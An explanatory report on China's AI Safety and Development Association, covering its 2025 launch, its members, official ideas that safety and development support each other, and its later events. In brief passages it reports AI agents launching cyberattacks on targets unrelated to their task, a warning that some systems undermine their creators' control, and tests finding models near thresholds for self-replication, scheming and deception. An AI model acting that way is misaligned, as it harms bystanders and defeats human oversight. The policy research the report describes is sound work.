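# The China AI Safety and Development Association and the Claim That Safety and Development Go Together

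## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and why was it created?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that work on artificial intelligence. Its members launched it in Paris in February 2025 and describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have created since 2023. Its main job is to represent China in talks with those institutes. It is not a regulator, and it does not test AI models itself, although several of its members do. Its Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, unlike the English name.

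*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the association was created. It was written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents.

### What an AI safety institute does

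An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body responsible for reducing the risks of AI. Some AISIs deal mostly with present harms, such as privacy violations and biased systems. Others concentrate on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm. Such harm could occur because someone misuses an AI system, for example to attack critical infrastructure, or because people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop it. Researchers usually associate catastrophic risk with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

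Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Guest divide the institutes' work into three categories: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. For its evaluations, the British institute initially planned to test, for example, whether a large language model could make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack, and both institutes later tested models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. They have also explored "safety cases", a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Both work with their counterparts abroad, sometimes under formal agreements.

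The Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with the companies but cannot stop their release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing.

Later institutes vary in structure and focus. The European Union's AI Office regulates and does almost no research, but it represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, as Elmgren and Guest observed in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Canada, France and India each spread the work across a network of existing organisations. France and India, which announced their institutes in January 2025, did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control, the concern that had prompted the first institutes. China also used a network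 but, at least on paper, kept its focus on catastrophic risk.

### From scientists' warnings to the Third Plenum

According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s. This concern reached policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times. But regulators had more immediate concerns, and their rules on deepfakes and generative AI aimed mainly at "content security", which meant stopping AI output from disturbing the information environment that the Communist Party manages.

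In 2023 Chinese scientists published more on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and built tests for catastrophic misuse. In May of that year leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November China sent a delegation to the Bletchley summit under a vice minister of science and technology, although some people fiercely opposed its attendance. China signed the summit's declaration, in which the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Britain and the United States introduced their AI safety institutes at the same meeting, and some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want a Chinese one.

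Public signs of this did not appear until the following summer. In June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the MIT professor Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July, two scientists explicitly called for a Chinese institute: Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

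The same month, the party gave its most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. At the Third Plenum, a meeting where the leadership sets out its economic and social plans for five years, it adopted a decision that included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal among public-safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but didn't specify which AI risks the leadership had in mind. In an accompanying explainer, officials wrote about employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu Province went further in the *People's Daily* and called for research on frontier safety technology.

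Many observers took the decision as a hint that a Chinese AISI was coming, which was an optimistic reading. The leadership had promised supervision, which would naturally mean overseeing models at home, and the association does not do this. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, similarly argued that China had so far built more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

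### Rival bids and China's absence from the 2024 network

Several groups wanted to be the national institute. Shanghai gained a local safety body in July 2024, and Beijing followed in September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October. Websites also appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AISI. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and when he spoke at the United Nations in September, one of his slides included the words "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", now the association's Chinese name. It is hard to tell whether he was describing a settled plan or making a bid for the national role.

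Meanwhile, the existing institutes organised without China. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments declared that they would link their institutes. Chinese representatives attended but did not sign the declaration. In November, the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not invited, Elmgren and Guest reported, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

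Analysts have offered several explanations, all based on circumstantial evidence. Elmgren and Guest pointed to infighting. Existing institutes differed so much that they gave China no clear model to follow, which left the location, personnel and goals of a Chinese institute open to dispute between Beijing and Shanghai, and perhaps within the party-state. DigiChina also raised bureaucratic friction and the lack of precedent for such a body. The rival bids support this account, as does the outcome, a coalition that spared the government from choosing among the bidders.

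Pride may also have played a part. China wants to lead in AI governance and usually prefers the United Nations as the venue, so it would not have looked good to follow a trend that London and Washington had started. Japan followed that trend closely enough to give its institute an English name. I would not give this explanation much weight.

 Within three months China had launched a body that advertised itself as an AISI equivalent, so the embarrassment cannot have been very great.

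The remaining possibility is that China was excluded or feared it would be. The organisers may have wanted a group of like-minded countries, and Chinese officials may have held back an announcement in case the group rejected them. Some US officials had reportedly opposed China's presence at Bletchley. The membership list also gives this account some support. DigiChina suggested that China was left out at least partly because it had no AISI, but Kenya and Australia were invited without one. China's failure to sign in Seoul can't have been decisive either, since Kenya hadn't signed. If neither was a requirement, the hosts could have invited China and chose not to. This doesn't explain why China had no institute, and DigiChina concluded that the back story was unclear.

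### The Paris launch and the people behind it

The association's website appeared shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, in English only and with many dead links. The association formally launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the summit. Two of its members' institutes, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, organised the event. The Tsinghua institute reported more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience above 140,000 in its own account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

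Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the meeting. He introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AISI, which would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with AISIs around the world. He also tied it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles China issued in October 2023. Yao spoke about the speed of AI progress and the need for cooperation on its risks. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gave a reason for having such a body. He argued that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology, and that the United Nations can do only so much about these risks.

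Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, groups the eight founding members as follows:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads.
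- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both under the industry ministry.

Most of these members were obvious candidates. Before the association existed, Elmgren and Guest identified five promising Chinese counterparts for foreign institutes in their survey for IAPS. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all became members, and Xue's institute joined as part of Tsinghua. The fifth, a national standards committee called TC260, did not join, nor did the two local bodies that had competed for the national role.

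CCID differs from the others because it had played only a small part in international AI discussions and much of its work is providing services to government and industry. It also coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues guessed that its role might be to provide administrative support, or to represent development interests against the safety constituency.

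The website named ten experts without giving their roles, and it did not name a director. Yao gives the association scientific standing. He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings. He has also warned bluntly in China, comparing advanced AI to a new species at a Shanghai conference in 2024 and saying that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue brings access to policymakers. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms on human control.

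Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, has been the association's main public voice, though its website does not mention her. She announced the association at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, where she urged the leading AI powers to leave room for work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Zeng, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, is on the website's list. His Beijing institute did not join, but the Institute of Automation, where he is a professor, is a founding member.

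### The founding initiative

At the launch the association presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". It made six proposals:

1. A global governance framework, with the United Nations as the central platform for consultation and the AISIs active in dialogue and the exchange of good practice. The international community should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
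2. Joint efforts against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Scientific consensus on risks and red lines, early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans, and more national spending on safety research.
4. More sharing of information among researchers, companies and governments about safety standards, regulation and technology.
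5. International research networks and expert panels to identify and assess AI risks.
6. Help from the leading AI countries for developing ones, through infrastructure, training and shared platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal stands out because France and India had said so little on the subject a month earlier. It is weaker in Chinese: the English version uses the word "thresholds", which implies a line that a model can be found to have crossed, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning about such systems. Neither version contains a figure, a test or a date. Most of the requests are addressed to governments, and the eight members made no specific commitments themselves.

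### Structure, resources and government status

The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, they could see no separate staff, research teams or budget. They compared it with the British institute, which had £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025 they wrote for AI Frontiers that the association still lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a Chinese-language website. The same three researchers wrote both accounts, so the second updates the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

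There is little sign that the association has changed since. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described it as a network of existing institutions, unlike CAISI, and said it does not evaluate models. In July 2026 Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance called it a "collaborative network" and named the same eight members in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), but gave no details of staff, budget or a secretariat. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, concluded after that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai that Beijing is assembling a distributed network of laboratories, governance institutes and standards bodies rather than a single British-style institute. None of this proves that the association has no money or employees. Somebody organises its events, and outsiders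 could easily miss a few people on Tsinghua's payroll.

The backers' aims help explain the association's structure. The scientists and policy experts who pushed for it appear to be sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and it gave them a recognised platform. Singer and colleagues think the government's support came more from a wish to take part in international discussions of frontier AI, including those outside the United Nations. A network served both purposes without creating a new bureaucracy or placing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. The launch abroad and the English-only website fit that account well.

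It is less clear how closely the government supports the association. It does not seem to be a government office, although some of its members are under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support", and the organisers of the Paris event said the same. In early 2025, however, Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. Singer and colleagues speculated that the backing might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency.

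In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". He was speaking at a session the association had organised at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference called this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's position fits the guess about the NDRC, but it does not establish which part of the state sponsors the association or what the support consists of. Three months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest still called the association's relationship with the state ambiguous.

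## What does it mean to say that safety and development support each other?

The idea in the association's name is older than the association and did not begin with AI. In a speech on internet policy in April 2016, Xi Jinping called security the precondition for development and development the guarantee of security, and said that the two should advance in step. DigiChina lists the balance between them among his core messages. The idea has since become a principle of economic planning. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, noted in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), an article for the party journal *Qiushi*, that the Central Committee had adopted "the coordination of development and security" as a principle for the current five-year plan.

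The pairing of safety and development entered AI regulation in July 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. Article 3 commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. The rules apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can build and study a model without following them as long as it doesn't release the model to the public there.

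### *Anquan* and the order of the name

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In discussions of AI safety institutes it means protection from harm that AI systems might cause, while in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity it mostly means protection from enemies and attackers. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and their choices differ. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at Davos in January 2025. In the official summary, the Chinese Consulate in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he speaks of balancing "development and security". Concordia AI reported him as saying, in the same answer, that development and *safety* do not contradict each other.

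The word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which also affects the argument. A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, listed slower development than other countries among the risks to national security, according to a summary by Concordia AI. If falling behind is a threat to *anquan*, then faster development counts as a safety measure, and the claim that the two support each other becomes partly true by definition. The claim is more interesting when safety means something narrower, such as preventing misuse and loss of control.

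The association's Chinese name follows the usual official order, with development first. The English name reverses it, and the association does not seem to have explained why. The most likely reason is that putting "AI Safety" near the front made the resemblance to other countries' AI safety institutes obvious to foreigners. Translation did not require the change, since DigiChina found an earlier website that used the same Chinese name and called itself the "China AI Development and Safety Network" in English. That site named no people or organisations behind it. The order is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, because the Chinese version is a stock phrase and the English one looks like marketing.

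People who say that safety and development go together can mean at least three things, and each would lead to a different policy.

### Brakes that let a car go faster

At Davos, Ding, one of the seven members of the party's top leadership body, compared AI to a car on an expressway. A driver who is not sure the brake works will not feel safe pressing the accelerator. On this view, safety is a means to development, because people and companies adopt a technology sooner when they trust it, and earlier adoption speeds up growth.

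This version is the easiest to accept, and it is true of many technologies. But the comparison only explains why a driver wants brakes. Brakes are useful because the driver sometimes uses them to slow the car, and Ding did not say what should make China slow its AI development. He came closest when he called disorderly competition between countries a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition".

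The driver has a good reason to check the brakes because he is in the car too. An AI developer may be far from any harm its system causes, so it may have less reason to check that the system is safe.

### Capability and safety on a 45-degree line

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, stated the position more precisely seven weeks before the Paris launch. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both improve at the same rate, so AI progress follows a 45-degree line. They think actual progress has fallen far below the line because capability has grown much faster than safety. They call the result "crippled AI" and expect it to undermine public trust and limit adoption, which is Ding's argument in reverse.

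The region well below the line contains "red lines" taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These cover systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. A "yellow line" of early-warning thresholds comes before them. Models that cross the yellow line would need stricter assurance than the basic testing required of other models. The laboratory later built a risk framework around such lines.

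An invented example shows what the law implies. Suppose that a model scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, which puts it 30 points below the line. Suppose also that safety research can add no more than 5 points a year. After two years, the result depends on how fast capability has grown:

| Capability growth per year | Capability | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 60 | 40 |
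| 5 points | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| None | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The researchers state the law as equal rates of progress, but equal rates only stop the gap from growing. Capability has to grow more slowly than safety to close the gap, which would take six years even if capability stopped growing. If safety cannot rise quickly, the developer must either slow capability or give up on reaching the line. Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They write that strict adherence is "not mandatory" and allow flexibility within a range, but they do not give the range.

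An angle of 45 degrees is meaningful only if capability and safety are measured on the same scale, and the paper does not provide one. If testers switched to an easier safety test on which the same model scored 80, the model would move onto the line without becoming any safer. The paper ranks trustworthiness in five levels, from reliable perception up to safe collaboration with people and other AI systems, and places OpenAI's o1-preview model at the second. But a ranking does not measure the distance between levels, so it cannot determine the slope of a line.

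Even with a common scale, equal progress might not be enough. If a new model could do ten times as much damage as the last one and its developers had halved the chance of a failure, expected harm would still be five times higher. The 45-degree law is therefore more useful as a criticism of the current state of safety than as a rule. In proposing it, researchers at a state-backed laboratory said publicly that safety is far behind.

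### Political security as the condition for growth

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin published an essay on the risks of AI in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) treats the essay as the clearest evidence that China's main debate is between control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

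Chen described six categories of risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development. Lee interprets security here as the political condition that allows development to continue. Catherine Thorbecke similarly wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart, rather than rogue AI.

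*Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a summary in the state newspaper China Daily, supports much of this. Chen wanted to promote development while strengthening security, and saw a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". But information was not his only concern, since he also discussed espionage, military affairs and the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, and one would expect a minister of state security to start with political security.

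Lee acknowledges that other parts of the government have other priorities. The NDRC and the industry ministry are central to the "AI+" programme, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The association's known ties, through CAICT, CCID and the NDRC's Huo Fupeng, are mostly to this part of the government. Chen's essay is good evidence of how the security ministry thinks, but much weaker evidence of what the association's members mean by safety. Their founding initiative treated disinformation as only one of several forms of misuse.

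Chen's version has an advantage over the brake comparison and the 45-degree law because it includes a ranking. An AI product that threatened the party's hold on power would almost certainly have to be withdrawn. There is no comparable ranking for a product that increases the risk of a catastrophe elsewhere.

### Where the position holds and where it fails

Safety and development support each other best when harm caused by a product also hurts its developer. A company whose product leaks data or gives dangerous advice may lose its users, and a government may ban the product. Chinese developers already face this kind of pressure. According to Lee, they usually worry more about breaking content rules than about some future capability threshold, because a violation can jeopardise their business. They have to comply in order to grow, but only because regulators have made compliance a condition.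 Regulators could also make managing catastrophic risks a condition of growth by attaching similar penalties to them.

The position is weakest when a developer gains from releasing early and other people bear the harm. A company that waits loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefits of its caution. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, describes such a race to the bottom in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. In such a case, better safety measures would have helped outsiders more than the developer.

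Countries can be in the same position as companies. A government that delays its own laboratories bears all the disadvantages of the delay but shares the benefit with its competitors.

The official formula calls for "balance" and "equal emphasis", which leaves whoever applies it to decide which goal should give way when safety and development conflict. Some Chinese statements come closer to ranking the two. Concordia AI quoted Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's 2025 work report, as saying that AI development should proceed "under the premise of ensuring safety". The essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations called "development first, governance later" untenable.

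A defender could fairly reply that broad principles rarely settle hard cases anywhere, and that detailed rules exist to do that. But this means readers cannot tell from the slogan how China weighs the two goals, and have to look at what Chinese officials and experts say when a real choice between them comes up.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open-source models

One such choice is whether to make powerful models open-source, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio discussed this at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the association's launch. Fu, a former diplomat, is the association's main public voice. Bengio is a Canadian AI researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*.

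Fu accepted that open source has risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). But she argued that it helps people find and fix safety vulnerabilities promptly, and that it fits the Chinese belief in developing AI for the people's benefit. She was more worried about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio thought bad actors could misuse open models, though he acknowledged that openness makes potential problems easier to identify. This account comes from Fu's own institute, so it may give his concession more weight than he did.

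Fu sees open release as serving both safety and development. It also serves Chinese interests, though that doesn't make her argument wrong. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Chinese models are also often cheaper to use than American ones.

Finding a flaw in a model does not fix it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, least of all someone who wants to exploit the flaw. This hardly matters for a model that can do little damage, so Fu has the better case there. Bengio's worry is more serious for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because open release would spread the technology at the expense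 of safety. The next day, the association's members presented its own initiative, which called for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. That goal is hard to reconcile with releasing every model openly.

### The September 2026 dispute over pacing

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, the day before Chen's appeared. He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He proposed to slow the growth of capability so that risk prevention could keep up, in three steps:

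1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

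Under pacing, developers would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's proposal is close to what the 45-degree law implies for a model far below the line, but he combined it with measures against China, which made sympathy in Beijing less likely. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger".

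Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, according to the Associated Press report *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He said all parties should work together. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cited remarks in the state-run *Global Times* in which the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

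The newspaper's experts objected more specifically. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua institute that helped organise the association's launch, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) put this commercial motive in its headline.

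The objection to the terms is serious because a country that is behind will stay behind if it slows down under rules the leader wrote. Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", and some analysts already see the chip controls as pacing that the United States has imposed on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise thought that Beijing wanted an equal role in setting AI standards.

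However, none of these objections is about whether frontier AI is moving too fast. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground on that question than people might assume. In September, China published a third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI upgrades itself.

There is little sign so far that Beijing would accept a slowdown on fairer terms. In November *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. That was unusually strong language for such an authoritative journal, but the article did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. *Qiushi* was not responding to an American plan, so the terms of Amodei's proposal cannot fully explain why it didn't.

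President Donald Trump also rejected restraint. He called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Before Xi visited Washington later in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. According to Lee, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Because the United States was also opposed, China would have had to slow down alone, so we can infer little from its refusal about what it would do if its main rival were willing to slow down too.

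## What has the association done since its launch?

The association's own record since its launch in Paris is short. In July 2025 it ran a plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where its members released voluntary commitments for AI companies. A year later it held a closed-door workshop at the same conference. Two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, have done much more in testing and standards, but under their own names.

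### The first safety plenary at WAIC

In 2025 the association organised a WAIC session on development and safety, its first major public activity since its launch. WAIC has more than 100 forums, but this was one of the three sessions that carry the most official weight, according to Concordia AI. In 2024 those three sessions dealt with global governance, industrial development and science, and no session at that level had explicitly focused on safety before 2025. The state broadcaster's announcement, CGTN's *Live* (2025), gave the theme in English as "AI Development and Security". The Chinese word *anquan* can equally well be translated as "safety" or "security".

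The three-hour session took place on 26 July. Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson attended. Huo Fupeng, the planning official who confirmed the association's government support at the session, also called for international cooperation on frontier safety research and standards. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning carries more weight than a professor's would because CAICT tests models, advises policymakers and helps write China's AI standards.

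On 25 July, three of the association's leading figures, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It called for global red lines that outsiders can verify and warned that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The three signed as individuals, and the document that the association's members released the next day was much milder.

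### What the companies promised

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat CAICT runs, published six safety commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed. At the plenary, CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID released a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) contains the Chinese and English texts, which name the association's members as the initiators and CAICT as the leader of the work. The association therefore mainly gave a wider platform to something CAICT had already started.

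The table compares the two versions, using Concordia AI's account of what changed.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments 1 to 5 | Safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency | Unchanged |
| Commitment 6 | Advance frontier safety research, with AI agents and embodied AI (such as robots) as named examples | Also prevent frontier risks and assess possible misuse in high-risk scenarios, with no technologies named |
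| Commitment 7 | None | Take part in international dialogue and share good practice on managing risks |
| Companies listed | 17 | 22 |

The new sixth commitment is broader but vaguer, because the framework does not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent. The second commitment has a similar gap. Under it, companies should have specialists attack their own models to find weaknesses before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, even though Yu raised the danger of weapons at the same session.

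Companies also set their own risk baselines. In the Chinese version, these should fit "actual needs", which the English version translates as "realistic". The framework does not require a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. According to the preamble, the purpose is to use a high level of safety to support high-quality development, through industry self-regulation. This resembles Ding Xuexiang's argument about brakes.

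The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society, while the English version calls it a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community". This suggests that the English text was written for an international audience.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, joined the second round. AI Frontiers included it among the original signatories but called it conspicuously absent in July. According to Concordia AI, a website run by CAICT and the alliance showed five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original 17, which would keep DeepSeek on the list. The framework's text names no companies, so it can't be used to check either account. Both could be right if DeepSeek kept its place from 2024 without endorsing the new version.

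It is also hard to tell what the signatories have done. The website summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, which CAICT had been collecting since March 2025. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them. CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to put the new framework into practice. Test results for each company would be much better evidence than the 43 summaries.

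### The closed-door workshop of July 2026

The association's next well-documented event was a private workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, held on the evening of 18 July 2026, again during WAIC. More than 70 people took part. The co-hosts were three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, according to one of those institutes, the Institute for AI International Governance.

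Yao opened the workshop by describing his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as three major risks. The second presumably refers to systems that act on their own over long periods, and the third to people losing mental skills as they rely on AI. He argued that countries build trust through open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

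The next three presentations were also about measurement. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Such models usually grade how well an organisation manages a problem, so a developer could score well and still build a dangerous system. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should have.

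All four named speakers came from only two of the eight members, Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. The foreign participants included members of the conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from embassies in China. The institute did not say whether any of them worked for an AI safety institute, and it reported no agreement or joint test. Its account also contains almost nothing about critical infrastructure, despite the title.

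The association said it would continue research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and represent China in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. The research plan goes beyond diplomacy, but the research presented at the workshop was its members' own work.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models

The most detailed part of that research appeared around the time of the 2025 plenary. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which is not a member of the association, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It covers the whole process, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to reducing risks and deciding who is responsible for them. An accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the thresholds to 18 leading models from China and abroad.

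The testers looked for danger in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

Each model's results placed it in a green, yellow or red zone, divided by the yellow and red lines of the 45-degree law. A developer can release a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red result should stop development or deployment. The commitments framework released at the plenary has no such stopping point.

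No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

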